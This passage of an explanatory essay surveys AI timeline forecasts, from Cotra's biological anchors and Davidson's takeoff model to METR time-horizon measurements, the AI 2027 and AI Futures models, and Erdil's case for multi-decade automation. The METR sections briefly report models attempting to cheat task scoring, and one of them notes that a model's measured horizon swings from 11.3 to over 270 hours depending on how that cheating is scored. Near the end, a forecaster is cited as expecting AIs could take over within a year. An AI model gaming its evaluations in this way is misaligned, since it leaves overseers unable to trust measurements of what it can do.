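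Faster growth in compute also makes an error in the estimated requirement matter less. If AGI needed 1,000 times more compute than expected, growth of 12-fold a year would make up the difference in under three years. At the 2.5-fold rate in Cotra's model, it would take about seven and a half years.

### Barnett and the width of the estimate

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, summarized the report for general readers and, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, called it the forecast he found most informative. Matthew Barnett also admired it, but in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* he argued that it should hardly change anyone's mind about the date. The report's distribution gives appreciable probability to requirements anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. Cotra also used single numbers for future hardware prices, algorithms and spending,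 so the final distribution did not include her uncertainty about those trends. Barnett had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away before reading the report, and he thought much the same afterwards.

Barnett also considered Cotra's hardware forecast too optimistic. The price of computation had recently been halving every three to four years, but Cotra assumed it would halve every 2.5. She gave two reasons: the faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived changes in the type of hardware, and an adviser had told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a large improvement. Barnett found neither reason strong and thought there was about an 80% chance that she was too optimistic. If prices halved every 3.5 years instead, hardware would improve by a little over four orders of magnitude in fifty years rather than six.

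A commenter who works in the chip industry added that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles roughly every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued, by about 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year. Another commenter replied that newer factories produce far more chips, so the cost per chip had stayed fairly steady.

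Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became director of the AI Futures Project, agreed with Barnett about the missing uncertainty, but argued that including it should also raise the chance of AGI by 2030, because more uncertainty spreads probability towards both earlier and later dates. He also suggested that the price of computation could fall faster for large AI training runs than in general, as companies built specialised chips and used less precise arithmetic.

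On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tested how far the median would move if he changed several inputs at once. He gave equal weight to five anchors and none to the genome, let prices halve every 3.5 years, cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed faster algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Faster algorithmic progress partly offset the other changes, so the test makes the model look somewhat more stable than it is. It still answers part of Barnett's objection, because exponential growth turns enormous differences in FLOP into differences of years or decades.

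Barnett was right that the distribution was too narrow. But forecasts since then have mostly moved earlier, as Kokotajlo's reply would suggest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, had also warned that the model was overconfident because it held key trends fixed, and he correctly expected algorithms to improve faster.

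### The trick that never works

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that an AI would work differently from a brain, so the computation it needs depends on what its designers know, which can't be inferred from the number of synapses or nematodes. He cited Moravec's forecast for 2010 as an earlier failure of the same method. He also expected the field to change so fundamentally before the 2050s that algorithmic progress would not follow a steady rate.

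Alexander illustrated the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build spaceships. The Moon travels through space, so he predicts that ships will too once they are as large as the Moon. His measurements might be good and the trend in ship sizes real, but size has little to do with whether a ship can travel through space.

Cotra's defenders have a partial answer to this. Epoch AI suggests treating the date at which training one enormous model becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound", because this is an unusually brute-force way to build AI and discovering a much better method would bring transformative AI sooner. This claim is weaker than a median of 2050, and it still assumes that training at that scale would be enough. Karnofsky stressed that even very large computing requirements would probably become affordable this century. Barnett replied that this conclusion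 came mainly from the assumption about falling hardware prices.

AI progress since 2020 has supported Cotra's central assumption better than Yudkowsky's alternative. More computation has kept producing more capable models, and no new approach had overturned that pattern when Alexander looked back in a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before 2050 whether deep learning succeeded quickly or people found something better. Alexander thinks this reasoning was basically sound, even though the new approach never appeared.

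The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a related complaint, that the report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper chips, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any amount of it becomes affordable, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander replies that a forecast can depend on such an assumption and still be useful for working out what follows from it. Nostalgebraist's more important point turned out to be that Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress rested largely on one paper about image recognition.

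Forecasters also have a lot of freedom in choosing the inputs. Kokotajlo recalls changing the values in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people may choose parameters that match what they already believe. Kokotajlo says that working with the model changed his mind, though he accepts that intuition plays a central part. Even if a forecaster chooses inputs to fit a conclusion, other people can see them and check each one against what happens.

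### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the world until the transformative model is finished. Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, dropped this assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, AI gradually takes over tasks as effective compute grows, including some in AI research and chip design. Automating those tasks speeds up AI progress, which leads to further automation.

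Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He called the difference in effective compute between these two points the effective FLOP gap. If, with 2020 methods, 20% automation needs 10³¹ FLOP and full automation needs 10³⁵, the gap is four orders of magnitude.

Suppose research consists of ten necessary tasks of equal size, and AI does two of them instantly and for free. The people who did those two can then help with the other eight, and research goes 1.25 times as fast. With five tasks automated it goes twice as fast, and with nine, ten times as fast, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. Davidson's equations are more complicated, because AI workers need compute to run and extra effort on one task can partly make up for too little on another. In his model,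 investment also rises as AI becomes more useful, which pays for more chips and more research.

Astral Codex Ten (2023) summarises the result as about three years from 20% to 100% automation, then significantly superhuman AI within another year. If effective compute grew a steady 3.6-fold a year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take just over seven years. Crossing it in three requires average growth of about 22-fold a year, so more than half of the reduction in time has to come from automation and extra investment.

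Several readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that software cannot do physical work such as fixing a leaking pipe. This limit applies to any definition that covers only cognitive work, but it matters for claims about the whole economy. One reader argued that the result depends on how easily AI can replace human researchers, which nobody had measured. Another, drawing on experience of how companies build models, said that the real constraint was engineering rather than money for compute. At each new scale, engineers have to find more data and get huge numbers of chips to work together, and they may not keep succeeding.

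Davidson's preferred settings put AGI, in the cognitive sense, at about 2040, and Astral Codex Ten gives his median as 2043. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, partly because she had come to expect spending and research to respond to progress in AI. Epoch AI later included the same feedback in GATE, a model of the whole economy.

### Why newer inputs give earlier dates

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements and projections. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, though the rates Cotra chose for the years after 2025 combine to only about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch's figures combine to 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms improving threefold. With these numbers, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

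Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year. Correcting that to threefold accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference in growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but they did not account for companies also training their largest models for longer.

Cotra started her estimate of algorithmic progress from the image-recognition study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise directly for a goal that nobody had reached. She said that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other input. Later work found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary roughly tenfold depending on the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching a 2012 image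 classifier was easy and left little to gain, while the most advanced models still had much more room for improvement.

Simple division gives nearly the same dates without Davidson's feedback. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, twelve orders of magnitude below the 10³⁵ in his model. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would close the gap in 21.6 years, in 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in 11.7 years, in 2032. The earlier date therefore doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own development, although such a speed-up would bring it forward.

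The date depends on compute continuing to grow. At Epoch's rates, effective compute has risen by about six orders of magnitude since 2020, so nearly six remain. They would take another five or six years at the same pace, but about nine if physical compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, and longer if algorithmic progress also slowed. Slower growth would therefore move the date into the mid-2030s or beyond. Companies cannot raise spending at the recent rate indefinitely, so the supply of chips, electricity and money matters even to someone who accepts the rest of the model.

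The requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is still a guess, because nobody knows what horizon a transformative model needs. Alexander argues that AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, which rules out the seconds-long anchor, and that few jobs require a plan lasting years. But Cotra's horizon is the length of experience a model needs in order to learn, whereas Alexander is comparing the length of the tasks a trained model can do. A model might learn mainly from short examples and still manage long projects. If so, the seconds-long anchor could be right, and the requirement would be several orders of magnitude lower than 10³⁵.

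## The view that measured capability trends give the date

Nobody can check an estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP until somebody trains a model with that much computation. But by 2025, AI systems could do enough skilled work for researchers to measure, so many forecasters switched from estimating how much computation a brain does to tracking the length of the tasks AI can complete and how quickly that length grows. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called METR's measurements of this trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

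Compute has not dropped out of these forecasts. The measurements replace the brain as a way of estimating how much effective compute is enough.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI attempt each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time people needed. The curve has roughly this form:

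**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the AI succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore thirty minutes.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

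The people in METR's comparison also start with no background in the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's original study, in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the measurements with 228 tasks instead of 170 and got the following values:

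| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

The doubling time is still 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, but 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. A working month is about 167 hours, five doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon. AI would reach that length in early 2027 at 89 days per doubling, or in the summer of 2028 at 196 days.

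Some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better on the whole but acknowledges that they probably measure a slightly different trend.

One of two later tests of the method, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (LessWrong, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, which METR treats as exact. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would affect any forecast that AGI arrives when the horizon reaches a particular length, because that forecast depends on how long the horizon is now as well as how fast it is growing.

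Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI went through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the fast growth in that period may have required little improvement in ability. But the horizon grew more than fivefold in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every four months, and all of that growth was in the harder range.

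The fast pace may also be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. They can do this quickly while reinforcement learning uses a small part of the compute budget. Once it takes a sizable share, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

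### Why readings above sixteen hours are unreliable

METR can locate a model's horizon only if its task set includes some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. By early 2026 the best models could do nearly everything in the set. The set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The results had also become sensitive to small statistical choices. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but hardly affected older ones. In May, METR added an early version of Claude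 Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A month later, the way METR scored cheating made an even larger difference. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted its attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The two figures are more than four doublings apart, or well over a year of progress even at the fast rate.

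Longer tasks would help, but work that takes people several days is seldom a self-contained problem with an automatic test. A participant in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggested that the horizon will eventually not be worth maintaining in its original form.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they also do worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported new measurements of the abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities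 were still improving exponentially. But when the models had to design new tests of AI ability, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks unaided, shows how large the difference can be. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

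Fitting a METR-style curve to these few numbers gives a 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend, but from a much lower level. If real work lags METR's tasks by a constant factor, the trend still gives a date, but a later one. Going from two hours to sixteen would take three doublings, or about fifteen months at the recent pace.

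In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the lag is growing. His evidence is that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart or *AI 2027* would imply. The same rough curve is consistent with this. It gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, though both values lie well outside the range of tasks used to fit it. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but not much more dependable on short ones. That is enough to help a researcher who checks the output, but Naam is probably right that it is not enough to replace one.

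### The accelerating curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* relied on a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods forecast when AI would reach the top score on a set of AI research problems, then added time for the differences between those problems and real work. The other extended METR's trend, with substantial weight on a version in which the horizon grows faster than exponentially, each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

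In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, and that version of the curve was the main target. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for *n* doublings is:

**D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)**

However large *n* gets, the total never exceeds 10*D*. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. If a superhuman coder is ten doublings away, the curve reaches it in about 29 months. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, the target would be twenty doublings away, and the curve would reach it in about 40 months. Under steady exponential growth, the extra ten doublings would add 45 months. The forecast date therefore depends much more on the shape of the curve than on the measurement of what AI can do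 today.

Titotal also objected that even the model's supposedly exponential version grew faster than exponentially, because it assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research by a growing amount. Extended backwards, the model implied slower past progress than METR had observed. Several other curves fitted METR's few data points about as well and gave very different dates.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* who worked on the model, accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but he still defended the idea of acceleration. He argued that an AI that can do anything an expert can, no matter how long the task takes, has an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the growth must become faster than exponential at some point before AI fully matches people.

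This is a good argument that growth will become faster than exponential, but it doesn't show that the change has begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The shorter doubling times since 2024 are some evidence for acceleration, but they could also result from a single change, such as the expansion of reinforcement learning, that moved AI from one steady rate to a faster one.

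The model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with a more elaborate one, the AI Futures Model, which follows AI development through three stages. Its date for full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's, mainly because the project assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

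The first ends with the Automated Coder, defined as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Larger training runs and better algorithms increase effective compute, and the time horizon grows with it. The Automated Coder arrives when the horizon reaches a length the forecaster chooses. Daniel Kokotajlo at first required an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered this to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

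In the second stage, AI acquires research judgement, or "research taste". Researchers with good taste pick more informative experiments and learn more from the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the best researchers have about four times the taste of a median researcher. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

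The third stage, self-improvement, leads to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the model's definition of AGI, so physical work does not count. The model then continues to superintelligence.

The model represents Dettmers's concern, that computation takes physical resources, with a schedule of how much compute the leading company will have. The company uses that compute to train models, run research experiments and run the AIs that write code. The AI Futures Project assumes that growth in both compute and human labour slows in later years. A shortage of chips, electricity or money would therefore be entered as a lower schedule, and the model would forecast slower progress. The model does not calculate how many chip factories or power stations its schedule requires, so anyone who thinks the schedule is unrealistic has to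 change it by hand. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, said in August 2026 that the figures had not been updated since December and that he now expected companies to invest more than the figures implied.

The model leaves out any acceleration in hardware, though very capable AI might design better chips or speed up their production. Halstead thinks that including this would make takeoffs longer than five years quite unlikely, so he shortens many of the model's slow takeoffs by hand, and Lifland makes a similar adjustment. If Dettmers is right that chips can't improve much more, the omission matters much less.

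An August revision moved in the other direction, making the fastest takeoffs less likely. The earlier version assumed that a better algorithm took effect at once. The revision added a delay, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit. This change reflects a weaker form of the objection that a self-improving AI must pay for its own training runs.

### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

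By the summer of 2026 the authors were less satisfied with the time horizon. They could not say what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. People also disagreed about how strongly the trend accelerates, and titotal had shown that the answer could change the forecast date enormously.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two more anchors. One is the revenue of the leading AI company, which they extend to a level that they think an Automated Coder would bring in. The other, which they prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no speed-up at all, so they assume that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

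**months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]**

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a final uplift of 20x, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

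The present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x, the bottom of a range METR had found in an experiment with software developers, as roughly a lower bound. METR thought the result was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes each task hard to time. Starting from 1.04x, the gain has to rise from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings, or about 45 months, and moves the date to the spring of 2030.

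A 25-fold disagreement about how much AI helps today therefore changes the forecast by only two years. An error in the doubling time matters more. If the gain doubled every ten months instead of every five, the forecast would grow from 21 months to 42, even if AI did double an engineer's speed today.

The evidence for that doubling time is thin. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff gave an uplift of 1.25x for a model released in September 2025 and 4x for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain, which is the uplift minus one, therefore rose from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

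The authors accept that the staff probably overestimate the benefit. They point out that a constant exaggeration would not affect the doubling time, which is true if everyone inflates the gain by the same proportion. But the first survey's figure is a median from a group chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second survey's is a geometric mean. Some of the apparent growth may come from comparing different groups and different averages.

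All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each anchor and all three rely on one forecast of effective compute. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own values. They acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

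### How the medians have moved

When Kokotajlo and his colleagues began writing *AI 2027*, its timing was close to his median, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication in April 2025 his median for AGI was 2028. The forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. They do not all concern the same milestone:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
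|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April; even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

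The April 2026 change came mostly from METR's newer data. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. They also gave some weight to the popularity of coding agents, to their assessment that events were keeping up reasonably well with *AI 2027*, and to researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner. In August Halstead published his own forecast for the first time, giving a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His version of the model gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he considered too confident.

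The largest revision followed METR's investigation of Anthropic. After eleven weeks with access to the company's internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

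Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given under a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

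They reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating the recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from using only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November. The date is later if the runs must also match a smaller acceleration in May.

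New evidence should change a forecast, so a median that moves back and forth is not necessarily a bad one. But the model had given this result less than a 4% chance, which suggests that something in the model was wrong, and the authors say they have not yet established what. Keeping only the runs that fit the new figure does not correct whatever caused the error.

The new figure is also uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate rests largely on easily checked tasks, which AI does best. In informal polls, staff told METR that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. With a present uplift of 12x instead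 of 2x, the August formula would have put the Automated Coder only four months away.

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier after METR's report, though they disagree about how much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and worries that people are starting to treat a possibility as the baseline. He also reports that Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

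Since August the forecasters have given dates conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier they had left this unclear, and some had allowed for deliberate slowdowns while others had not. The dates must still account for a shortage of chips, but not for a pause ordered by a government. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If these companies slow down, the milestones could arrive years later than forecast, which would not show that the forecasters were wrong about the technology.

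## The view that automation of the wider economy will take decades

METR's tests and the surveys of Anthropic's staff mostly measure software work and AI research. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) forecasts when AI will take over remote work, which excludes physical work, across the whole economy. In April 2025 his median date for full automation of remote work was around 2045, and he gave it roughly a 30% chance of happening within ten years. His median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was at least a decade later.

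### Choosing a trend

People who expect automation soon often argue that AI has come so far in five years that it can't have much further to go. Erdil replies that they are extrapolating without saying which trend they are extending. No test measures how much of the world's remote work AI could do, and nobody knows how impressive a system has to be before it can do all of it. The share of American income that goes to workers is at least a measure of automation, but extending its trend would put full automation a century or more away.

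Erdil thinks revenue is the most reliable guide. He uses Nvidia's because the company publishes accounts every quarter and sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI. First he estimates the revenue full automation would bring in. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so he multiplies by four to get $30 trillion, then lowers this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

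If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years (2032 or 2033). But since early 2023 its annual revenue had risen by a fairly steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil considered the slower projection far too pessimistic and chose a path between the two, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% every time revenue doubles.

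This is the opposite of the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*. On Erdil's path each doubling takes 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, times as long as the one before. Suppose that revenue has seven doublings to go, enough to raise it from $156 billion to $20 trillion, and that the first takes a year. The total is then:

**1 + 1.43 + 1.43² + … + 1.43⁶ ≈ 26 years**

Without the slowdown, the seven doublings would take seven years. Erdil says that the exact figure of 30% isn't essential, because any slowdown would lead to a multi-decade forecast. That claim is too strong, since the doublings would take about 15 years if the growth rate fell by 20% per doubling, and just under ten if it fell by 10%.

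His main precedent for a slowdown is the internet. Internet companies' total revenue grew from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about once a year. It has doubled at most twice since then, after inflation. Anyone who extended the trend in 2000 would have been badly wrong, though anyone who predicted in 1995 that growth was about to slow would have been five years too early.

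### Why he expects no shortcut

Forecasters with shorter timelines answer that AI will speed up its own development before revenue growth has time to slow. Erdil doubts that AI can automate AI research much earlier than other remote work, because research involves far more than writing code and interpreting results. He also thinks that research needs chips and data as well as thought, and that many of the best software improvements only work in very large training runs. He concedes that these arguments "are not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

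He also expects AI to need a lot of compute to do ordinary work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at longer tasks such as the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. This fits Moravec's paradox, and Erdil expects the speed advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that human brains do well.

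AI's earnings in early 2025 were consistent with this view. The world's data centres had computing power equal to a few million H100s, one of Nvidia's main AI chips, and the AI industry earned perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year. That is roughly $10,000 a year per chip, about the same as world output per person. Erdil found that revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT's launch, so all the growth in revenue had come from adding chips.

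Erdil therefore suggests that AI work will overtake human work in economic importance when AI chips do more computation than all human brains. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, eight billion people perform 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equal to four million brains. Erdil estimates that a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years if present trends continue, so $10 trillion a year would pay for 10²⁶ FLOP/s, more than ten times the human total.

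This calculation supports a date around 2045 less firmly than it appears to. The total computing power of the stock of chips needed to grow about 2,000-fold. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power sold each quarter recently has, it would reach that level in a little over eight years. Like the revenue argument, the calculation gives 20 years only if growth slows. The target may also be too high, since most of the world's eight billion people do not have remote jobs.

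### Where the value of AI would come from

Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will change the world mainly by taking over ordinary jobs, whereas many AI company leaders expect it to do so mainly through science.

Erdil and Barnett begin with how much research and development (R&D) has contributed to past growth. American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, private R&D contributed 0.2 percentage points of that, and they add another 0.2 for public research, bringing the R&D share to about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. American companies spend about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion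 on R&D, and the economy pays about 20 times as much for labour in general as for research labour. An AI that could do any job would therefore earn most of its money outside research. A company doing research also captures only part of the benefit, because others can copy what it finds.

Erdil and Barnett also think that researchers will be among the workers who are harder to replace. They looked at 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six. Of the five most important tasks, it was enough for only one. The others included following safety procedures with toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They conclude that AI able to do all of a scientist's work would already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. The public would notice, because several waves of job losses would come before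 any dramatic acceleration in science or economic growth.

The medical scientist is a poor model for AI researchers, whose automation matters most to short timelines. AI researchers do nearly all their work at a computer, so AI could automate their jobs while most laboratory work still needed people. The historical figures are also a poor guide, because R&D contributed a fifth of productivity growth when researchers were scarce and expensive, and it might contribute much more if companies could suddenly employ millions of them. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating research alone would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They dispute only that research would be the most valuable use of such an AI.

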